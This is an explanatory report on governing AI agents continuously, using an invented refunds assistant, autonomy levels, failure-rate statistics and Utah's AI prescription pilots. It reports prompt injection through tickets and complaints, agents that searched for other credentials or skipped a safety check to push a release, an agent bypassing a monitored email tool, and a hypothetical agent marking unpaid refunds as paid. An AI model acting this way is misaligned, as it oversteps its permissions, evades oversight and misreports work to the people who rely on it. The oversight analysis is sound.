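# Governing AI systems continuously as they move from answering questions to taking actions

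## What changes when an AI system starts to act

An AI agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A system that searches for flights, picks one and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to book a flight is not. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do and who is responsible for it, and making sure somebody notices when it goes wrong.

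Organisations that used language models only to answer questions could do most of their governance before release. They tested the model, wrote rules for its use, and then relied on readers to spot mistakes in its answers. An agent, however, may send an email or move money before anyone reads its output. Agents therefore need continuous governance, which means setting, enforcing, checking and revising the limits on an AI system throughout its operation as well as before release. A provider, which supplies the AI system, and a deployer, which puts it to use, often share this work. A deployer that buys its agent from outside may have only limited information about how it works.

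There is no agreement on exactly which AI systems count as agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead of giving a definition: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA adds that most agents in companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some freedom to choose.

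### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up an order or send a payment. To build an agent, the developer adds instructions (a standing description of the agent's role and limits), memory (stored information from earlier conversations or company documents) and tools (outside software such as a database, an email account or a payment service). Each request the agent makes to a tool is a tool call.

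In outline, a run starts when a customer's message arrives. The surrounding software combines it with the instructions, any relevant memory and a list of the available tools, and passes everything to the model. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. If it produces a tool call, the software executes the call and passes the result back to the model along with the earlier material, and the model produces the next step. The loop repeats until the model gives a final reply or the run hits a limit. This design is useful for governance because the model only proposes a call and other software executes it, so a check can be placed between the two steps.

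In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that without tools, the user becomes the model's hands, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email one suggestion at a time. Granados considers this a drawback because the model cannot see what is really happening and has to guess. It was also a safeguard, because a person performed every action and could decline to.

Two protocols, or shared technical standards, have made agents much easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, links AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links agents to each other. Each A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address. Any other agent can look up the card and pass on a task without a person arranging the handover. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A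 joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, and that its first stable version appeared in March 2026 with signed cards, which let one agent verify another's identity. Each new connection also gives attackers another way in. IMDA warns that an MCP server from an untrusted source may contain code that copies the user's data out.

Some agents don't need such a list of connections. A computer-use agent operates an ordinary browser and desktop by clicking and typing, and can do more or less whatever a person at that computer could do.

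### Five stages, from answering to paying

A chatbot becomes an agent in several stages. It may first answer questions, then retrieve information, call tools that change something, coordinate with other agents, and finally initiate business actions by itself. Each stage keeps the risks of the earlier ones and adds its own. An invented example will show how the stages differ. A retailer's refunds assistant starts out explaining the refund policy and ends up paying refunds.

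While the assistant only answers questions, the new risk is that it gives a customer false information, such as a return period of sixty days when it is thirty. The error does no harm until someone acts on it. The customer could catch it before then, but most customers who ask about a refund policy do so because they don't know it. The retailer can still manage this stage in the familiar way, by testing answers before release and correcting those that turn out wrong.

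Next the assistant looks up orders. It changes nothing in the database, but it can now disclose another customer's address or purchases. It also reads text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads divert it from its user's task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing such instructions and then discloses account data. The customer in the conversation might notice a stranger's order on the screen, but only after the disclosure, and an attacker who arranged it is unlikely to report it. Access limits therefore first become necessary at the retrieval stage. The assistant should be able to read only the records of the customer it is serving, and the database should enforce that limit regardless of what the model's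 instructions contain.

A lookup is already a tool call, but the third stage begins when the calls write as well as read. The assistant now drafts a refund, and a member of staff releases it. An agent may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, so that a refund of 40 euros becomes one of 400 or is applied to the wrong order. The staff member can catch such errors by checking each refund, but people check less closely as requests for approval pile up, a decline known as approval fatigue. This stage first requires an approval step between the proposal and its effect. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval in the system wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. In the refunds example, the assistant's account would have no permission to release money.

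At the fourth stage, the assistant consults a fraud-checking agent before it drafts anything. If the fraud agent's database lookup fails and it replies that it found no sign of fraud, the assistant takes this as clearance. A refund can then go to a fraudster even though both agents acted defensibly. IMDA gives a related case, in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold, and nobody has decided which goal takes priority. In the fraud case, the staff member who releases the refund is unlikely to notice the error, because they see only the final draft with a line reading "fraud check passed". Only someone who can see what both agents did could catch it, so the agents need a shared trace, which is a linked record of every step in a run. The trace must follow the task from one agent to the other and show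 which agent did what.

Finally, the assistant pays refunds itself. Its behavior is no more unusual than before, but people now review refunds only after the money has gone out, if at all. Accountants may find a discrepancy at the end of the month. Customers will complain if they receive too little, but most won't report an overpayment. The retailer now needs an automatic check on every payment before it goes out, and a way to stop the assistant and recover the money. A policy engine can do this checking. It is software that runs outside the agent, tests each proposed action against rules, and then allows, changes or blocks it.

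Suppose that at this last stage the invented assistant takes 10,000 consequential actions a week, meaning actions that move money, change a customer's record or send a message on the retailer's behalf. Of these, 20 would do harm if nothing stopped them. That is one in 500, or more than a thousand a year. Reviewing every action for one minute each would take about 167 hours a week, the working time of more than four full-time staff. A weekly spot check of 100 random actions would miss all 20 harmful ones about 82% of the time.

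An automatic check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. If the retailer used a check with a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check would block 15 of the 20 harmful actions each week, along with about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Most of the blocked actions would be legitimate refunds, and five harmful actions would still get through.

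Agents at this stage are already consumer products. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to a cheaper subscription tier (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. Its main rival, Meta's Muse, came out on 8 September and reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026). Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

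OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, was more restricted. *Introducing Operator* states that the agent should ask before submitting an order or sending an email, and that OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions. Users had to watch it work on email and financial sites.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

A refund can go wrong for quite different reasons. The clearest classification is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the engineering of a safety feature for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. It lists four causes: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

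An overeager agent pursues the goal its user set but takes steps the user would not approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Overeagerness is hard to detect because the action looks like sensible problem-solving. When handling a complaint about a late parcel, the refunds assistant might refund the delivery charge, as asked, but also cancel the rest of the order.

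An honest mistake, in Anthropic's sense, is a misjudgement of what an action will affect, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's work for its own. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. When a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers, the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague. This could be called a mistake about which job the user meant, or overeagerness, because the agent guessed when it could have asked. The retailer's agent would make an equivalent error if it refunded the wrong one of two orders with similar numbers.

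In prompt injection, the fault starts outside the system. A customer's complaint might contain an instruction, invisible on the screen, to send the refund to a different bank account. The fourth cause is misalignment, in which an agent pursues a goal of its own. In the refunds example, the assistant might mark unpaid refunds as paid because its training rewarded closed cases. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

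The immediate defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. The cause matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide what to fix. Clearer limits on what a request authorises would help with an overeager agent but do little about an attacker who can plant text in complaints.

Anthropic's list comes from one company's experience with agents that write code, and the mix may differ elsewhere. It also has no obvious place for unfairness, which IMDA counts among the main harms agents can do, alongside erroneous and unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. For example, an assistant might refuse more claims from customers who write in broken English without any single refusal looking wrong, so the harm would show only in the pattern across thousands of decisions.

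### Why review before release falls short

A review before release rests on the assumption that the system will keep behaving as it did in testing. Kaptein and colleagues explain why this assumption fails for agents. They describe an agent's behaviour as an execution path, the sequence of steps it takes on one run of a task, including each step's inputs and outputs. The same agent may take a different path each time it receives the same task, and the paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. Ordinary business software calls services in a fixed order, which a reviewer can read in the code. An agent's model chooses the tools, their order and their inputs during the run, based on what it has found so far.

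Testing therefore covers only a sample of a very large set of possible runs, and a sample can miss rare harms. Suppose the invented retailer tests 500 realistic actions before launch, each with the same one-in-500 chance of harm as in live use. There is a 37% chance that none is harmful and the assistant passes. The retailer would need to test about 1,500 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Even then, it would know that the problem exists but not much about the forms it takes.

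More testing cannot fully repair this, because harm may lie in a sequence whose steps are all harmless. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a customer database or by emailing an outside address, but if it does the first and then the second, it may have leaked the database. Kaptein and colleagues extend the point to pairs of agents in a bank, one advising on a confidential deal and the other trading, with a legal barrier between them. If the advising agent reads the deal documents and then delegates a task to the trading agent, restricted information can cross the barrier even though each agent stayed within its own permissions. The same problem can arise with the refunds assistant. Suppose a customer asks it to update the bank details on an account and, ten minutes later, to refund a recent order. The assistant is allowed to do both, but if that person has stolen the customer's password,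 the two steps together make a theft. A reviewer who approved "change bank details" and "pay refund" as separate functions would have missed it. The remedy is a rule that makes permission for each step depend on the steps before it.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments. Experiments aren't needed to show that inspecting actions separately will miss a violation that consists in their combination. But the paper does not establish how much of the harm that agents do in practice takes this form. The incidents Anthropic describes are mostly single commands that a careful observer could have recognised as dangerous at the time.

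A system's behaviour can also drift after the review, meaning that it changes over time because of a new model, new data or new use. The provider may replace the underlying model while the retailer's instructions stay the same, or customers may discover that a certain way of phrasing a complaint gets results. Agents that can write and run code can also create new tools for themselves. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own program for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that its owner monitors. They regard this as an emerging concern, because most agents in companies cannot run code so freely.

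The review before launch is still useful. Testing will find an assistant that regularly picks the wrong tool, and it is far better to discover that before customers do. IMDA recommends testing first, then a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. It also suggests that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. If every refund follows the same six steps, the retailer can write those steps as ordinary software and avoid much of the problem.

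### Action space and autonomy

When an agent is the right choice, its owner can separately limit its action space and its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent is permitted and able to take. It depends on which tools the agent has and what permissions come with them, including whether it can reach outside systems or only internal ones, and whether it can write or only read. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to act without a person's involvement. It depends on how closely the instructions prescribe each step and how often a person must approve its actions.

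An agent's autonomy is separate from its power to act, though people tend to conflate them because agents with many tools often work alone as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, illustrates the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs all day in the background without supervision, it has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power to do anything. Another agent may have dozens of tools but stop to ask its user before using them. IMDA makes the same distinction for programming agents. One agent can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure.

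Restricting the action space is a sturdier protection than requiring approval, but it also reduces the system's usefulness more. If the refunds assistant has no access to the payment system, it cannot pay a wrong refund, however badly the model misreads a complaint. If it has access but needs approval, the protection depends on the person who approves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges, in a discussion of how AI companies measure risk, that an agent that could do something dangerous after one simple click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

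The first version of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, defined autonomy as deciding "when and how to act". The May revision kept only "how". The older wording fits the newest products better. A Dot that watches a user's work and begins a task unprompted has decided when to act, which earlier systems left to people, even if it then follows a strict procedure.

IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement and cites the Knight Institute essay as its source. The essay, however, has five levels of autonomy, each named after the role that remains for the user.

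| Degree of involvement in IMDA's framework | User's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The invented refunds assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action | Operator (level 1) | Staff approve every lookup, message and refund |
| Agent and human collaborate: approval at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time | Collaborator (level 2) | Staff release each refund and can take over the conversation |
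| No separate degree | Consultant (level 3): gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over | Staff comment on a plan for a disputed claim, and the assistant revises it |
| Agent operates, human approves: approval only at critical steps or failures | Approver (level 4) | Staff see only refunds above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes: no approval, possibly an audit afterwards | Observer (level 5) | The assistant pays all refunds, and staff read the records later |

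The match is loose in places. At the essay's first level, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help, which is much more than approving its proposals. At its fifth level, the user can read the activity logs but can control the agent only with an emergency off-switch. The essay says the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

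The essay's larger claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a modest one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. That seems right, and it means a company whose agent pays refunds unsupervised chose that arrangement and can't excuse it by pointing to the model's abilities. But the choice is harder to pin down than a table of levels suggests. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, rates one OpenAI product at levels 2 to 4 in its entry on *ChatGPT Agent*. The user can take over the work and hand it back, which is level 2. The agent can ask for feedback, which is level 3. If no answer comes, it can in some cases carry on, which is level 4, so the user may have granted that extra autonomy just by being away from the desk.

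## Deciding how much autonomy to grant and when to raise it

An organisation that treats autonomy as a design decision has to make that decision separately for each action its agent can take, and again whenever something changes. The owner describes the task, scores each action by the harm a mistake could do, and chooses a starting degree of autonomy. The owner also decides what evidence would justify raising it and which events will require lowering it or doing a new assessment. The owner should write all this down before launch, because once the agent is running and saving money, it is tempting to set the threshold at whatever the agent has already achieved.

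### Scoring each action

The task description should cover what the agent is for, who can send it requests, which tools it can call and who writes the text it reads. For the text, IMDA suggests taint tracing, a security method that maps every route untrusted data can take through a system. For the invented refunds assistant, the map would show a route from the wording of a customer's complaint to the amount field of a payment, which the retailer should find before a customer does.

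The owner then scores each action on four points. Severity is how much harm a mistake would do. Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the mistake, and IMDA notes that undoing one gets harder when the action creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Reach is how many people, records or systems a mistake could affect, including any times the agent repeats it before someone notices. Data sensitivity is how private the information is, and it matters more if the agent keeps that information in memory between sessions.

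All four points concern how much damage a failure would do. IMDA lists separate factors that affect how often failures happen, including complicated tasks, exposure to outside systems and a vendor that reveals little about its product. The agent's autonomy is also on that list, because an agent that chooses every step is less predictable than one that follows a procedure. A risk assessment made while staff approved every action is therefore out of date once they stop.

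Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored requests this way before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and status questions, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent proposes a fix and the employee who made the request confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer regularly audits a cross-section of the agent's recorded reasoning. Another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent changes anything. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

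Asking whether people can realistically review an action is a good addition to the four scores. If nobody can properly check a severe action in the time available, an approval step is only a formality, and the agent shouldn't be able to take that action.

Some actions in the lowest tier can do lasting damage, although the case study describes them all as reversible. An engineer can reset a password a second time, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nobody can take back what the impostor read in between. The tier also includes requests for access, while changes to permissions are in the forbidden tier, even though granting access often means changing permissions. Scores should depend on what an action does, not on what the request form calls it. The case study reports that Dayos cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year but gives no error rate for any tier.

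For the refunds assistant, the retailer's scores might look like this:

| Action (invented example) | Severity | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | Data | Starting arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refund policy | Low | Yes, with a correction | One customer | None | Assistant acts, staff read a sample |
| Look up the logged-in customer's order | Low | No | One customer | Personal, but the customer's own | Assistant acts, staff read a sample |
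| Refund up to 50 euros | Low | Sometimes | One customer, but thousands of times a week | Payment details | Staff release each refund |
| Refund above 50 euros | Moderate | Sometimes | One customer | Payment details | Staff release each refund |
| Change a customer's bank details | High | Rarely, once money has gone out | Every later refund to that customer | Bank details | Assistant has no access |

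It makes more sense to start from severity and let the other three scores only tighten the result than to average all four or let the worst one decide. A wrong refund of 20 euros is a mild mistake, but the assistant could repeat the same misreading of the policy thousands of times before the monthly accounts, so small refunds start out needing approval. Averaging could let an action with a disastrous worst case pass because its reach is small. If the worst score decided, the assistant could never send a thank-you note, because nobody can recall an email.

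Starting this way is expensive. If the assistant drafts 6,000 refunds a week and staff spend a minute checking each one, the checks take 100 hours a week. But they give the retailer evidence as well as protection, because each time a clerk corrects a draft, the retailer learns of a failure before it does harm.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose staff have checked 500 drafts and found nothing wrong. The assistant's true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

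p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by n, unless n is small. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. A system with a failure rate above the bound would get through all n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

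| Cases with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | about 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

A hundred flawless cases are compatible with 300 harmful actions a week, even if they feel like a lot to the person who checked them. Even 1,500 flawless cases only rule out a rate of harmful actions above one in 500, which is the hypothetical retailer's current rate.

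The retailer can work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. Say it pays 5,000 small refunds a week, averaging 25 euros, and will accept losing 500 euros a week to mistakes. That allows 20 wrong refunds in 5,000, or 0.4%, which takes about 750 clean cases to support. It needs to count larger refunds separately. If it also pays 1,000 of those a week, averaging 250 euros, the same loss allows only two mistakes, or 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean cases to support.

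The trial can continue after a failure, but it has to run longer. With one failure, the retailer would need about 1,200 cases in total to support a failure rate of at most 0.4%. It should set the number of cases and the permitted failures in advance. Otherwise it may restart after each failure until it gets a clean run. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without a failure, and about a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Restarting is legitimate only after someone has found and fixed the cause of the failure.

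The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound for 500 apparently clean cases doubles to 1.2%. If they catch a quarter, it is 2.4%. Refund failures are easy to miss because customers seldom report an overpayment, and approval fatigue alone can produce a spotless record. The retailer can estimate how many failures its reviewers miss by having a second person recheck some of the approved drafts without seeing the first decision.

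Unrepresentative cases do as much damage and are harder to spot. If one claim in twenty involves a dispute, 500 cases include about 25 disputes. Even if the system handles all 25 correctly, that only shows that its failure rate on disputes is below 11%, compared with 0.6% for all claims. Attackers are a worse problem because their attempts aren't random. Someone who finds a phrase that triggers a refund will use it repeatedly and pass it on, so the failures cluster. Fraudsters may also not try until they learn that people no longer review small refunds, in which case the record from the period of human approval won't include their attacks.

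Finally, the record counts only for the system that produced it. If the provider replaces the model, the new one starts with no cases, however similar it seems.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is running a public test of staged autonomy in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes.

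In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

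The design has much in its favour because it sets thresholds in advance and does not let the company promote its own system to greater autonomy. The state also looks for evidence before any patient is involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to supply a demonstration version that officials can test and attack, and the office brings in outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience.

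The numbers are small, however. A hundred patients without a serious adverse event would support only the conclusion that the rate of such events is no more than 3%. That rate would apply to the system and two physicians together, because the physicians would have stopped the worst prescriptions. For the system alone, the first stage measures only how often the physicians agree with it. Five disagreements in 100 would meet the target, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Some disagreements would be harmless, since dermatologists differ among themselves, but the percentage doesn't separate these from dangerous prescriptions.

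The second stage is the first to show what happens when the system prescribes by itself. If it adds 400 patients and none has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is about 0.75%, or one patient in 130. That rate of serious harm would be unacceptable for acne treatment. The trial alone cannot establish that the system is safe, so most of the reassurance has to come from the choice of condition, which Nolla calls "well understood, low risk".

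Errors that affect only rare patients are also hard to detect. If 2% of users have a condition that changes which treatment is right, 500 patients would include about ten of them, and ten cases without an error can only rule out failure rates above 26% for that group. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, provided that patients report them through the app instead of going to another doctor. The 10% sample is better at catching frequent errors than isolated ones. It would miss a single bad prescription 90% of the time, but if there were 20 in a month, it would miss all of them only about 12% of the time.

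In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions would not have met the agreement target Nolla has to reach. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

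Doctronic's system also covers a much wider range of cases than acne. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that it covers 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 were spread evenly across the list, each drug would have had little more than one case. Counting reviewed cases separately for each class of drug would be far more informative, especially for medicines that need frequent dose changes. The legal and ethical analysis described in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* identifies those medicines as a particular risk.

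### Lowering autonomy again

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract for Nolla's pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months from the day the service opens. It limits the service to an approved proposal, which can change only with written approval signed by all parties. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm that the system's outputs cause. A company that governs its own agents can borrow the time limit and the restricted scope. Permission should expire unless somebody renews it, and it should cover only the system that the owner assessed.

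Four kinds of change call for a new assessment before they go live:

- **A new model.** The count of clean cases returns to zero. The retailer can rebuild part of it quickly by running the new model on recorded claims, with payments disconnected, and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. Its contract with the provider should require notice of any replacement.
- **A new tool.** The new actions need scores, and so do their combinations with the old ones. A tool that changes delivery addresses looks harmless until the assistant can also send replacement goods.
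- **A new data source.** Each one brings in text from new authors, some of whom may plant instructions in it.
- **A new user group.** If the retailer opens the assistant to customers in another country, its record includes none of their cases, and the law on refunds may differ.

Rewording a single instruction may also alter thousands of decisions. IMDA's May revision added advice on managing changes because a minor one can have an outsized effect in a complex system. Restarting a 1,500-case trial after every small edit would be excessive, so a sensible compromise is to run a fixed set of difficult test claims after each one.

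Other events should lower autonomy at once, with the assessment to follow. For the refunds assistant, these might be a wrong payment above 500 euros, three similar complaints in a day, or a second reviewer who disagrees with more than 1% of a sample. Raising autonomy should require a signature from someone accountable for the result, but any member of staff on duty should be able to lower it. The reduction can be limited to the affected task, so an assistant that mishandles small refunds can still explain the policy. Drift may occur without any identifiable event, so the triggers depend on monitoring to detect it.

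All of this assumes that the retailer can return to human review. If it has dismissed the clerks who once released refunds, it can't restore 100 hours of weekly review at short notice. It has to keep some trained staff in reserve or accept that refunds will be delayed.

### How people grant autonomy in practice

Individual users of agents rarely set thresholds like these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes in detail what they do instead, using two sources of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which outside developers use its models. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each call only with its immediate context and could not join calls into complete runs. The second source was Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions.

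New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve each action and instead intervene when they see a problem.

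That is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more skeptically, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions are also ordinary quality control. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also probably those for whom the tool worked well, so comparing them with newcomers partly compares different kinds of people. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, and some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves.

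The method also suits programming better than payments, because a user can watch code being written for several minutes and test it before release. A payment goes through too quickly for the user to interrupt it.

Claude Code limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. An owner should welcome these questions but not rely on them as a control, because an agent is least likely to ask when it is confidently wrong.

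On the public API, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on highly complex tasks (67% of calls), where one might want it most, than on the simplest tasks (87%).

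Anthropic's model Claude made these judgements. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, although they validated the method on internal data where they could. They found that Claude often identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably lower. Claude also rated each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not determine whether any of the trades were real. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

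The 0.8% figure is the one people are most likely to quote out of context. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a developer can usually restore the previous version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the refunds assistant would send in almost every conversation. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. Because the researchers saw each call in isolation, they could not count harm from a sequence of reversible steps. The data come from one provider and cover late 2025 to early 2026.

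Anthropic's later work has a different focus. In one report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, mainly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well the company can oversee agents on its own systems. A product change matters more for the February figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that users on three of its plans now start in a mode that lets the agent work for longer without them. The earlier 20% reflects the previous default for those users, which was manual approval.

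### Whether there should be a ceiling

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in its data, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, 99.9% of Claude Code turns were shorter than about 42 minutes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI make a similar case, according to The Decoder. All three companies sell agents, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

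By contrast, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom the Anthropic study cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

The comparison with METR's figure is weaker than it first seems. Anthropic acknowledges that one number measures the difficulty of a task and the other measures how long an agent actually runs. More importantly, METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate. That is impressive in a capability test, but a retailer would switch off a refunds assistant that was right half the time. Only evidence that an agent fails fewer than one time in 500 can justify leaving it unsupervised, and evidence that it can do the task at all is not enough.

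Excessive caution has drawbacks too. The invented retailer's customers wait longer for their money, and Nolla presents its service as a remedy for the delay and expense of seeing a dermatologist. Anthropic warns against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument is persuasive for small, frequent and recoverable actions. An agent that has correctly handled thousands of 20-euro refunds, under a limit it cannot change, should be allowed to pay the next one without approval.

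The case for a ceiling on autonomy is strongest for rare actions with severe consequences. Suppose an agent changes security permissions ten times a week. It would need almost three years to collect 1,500 clean cases, and its provider would probably replace the model more than once in that time, resetting the count to zero each time. Simulated cases could fill some of the gap, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. There may never be enough evidence to justify full autonomy for such actions, so a person should continue to make the decision, or the agent should not be able to take the action at all. This limit is narrower than a ban on developing fully autonomous agents, and it is compatible with Dayos's plan to reconsider some of its forbidden actions as safeguards improve.

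## Giving each agent an identity, an owner and limited permissions

A rule that the refunds assistant may not change bank details has no effect until software blocks the attempt. To do this reliably, the software must identify the agent making the request and whoever it is acting for, and check what each is allowed to do. Someone therefore has to list the agents, put a person in charge of each, and give each agent its own credentials and limits, in roughly that order.

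### Finding every agent

A company builds some of its agents, and others arrive as new features in software it already rents. Staff bring in more without telling anyone. For example, an employee who links a personal Dot to a work mailbox gives an outside agent access to company data, and the IT department may never find out.

No single search finds every agent. Purchase records show paid subscriptions, sign-on logs show which outside applications staff have connected to company accounts, and network logs show traffic to model providers. It also helps to ask staff, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

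Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Say the invented retailer finds 40 agents in its sign-on logs and 30 by asking staff, with 20 on both lists. Staff therefore knew of half the agents in the logs. If they know of half of all agents, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so both searches missed about 10. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Both will miss an agent on a private account that its user prefers not to mention, so the real total is probably higher.

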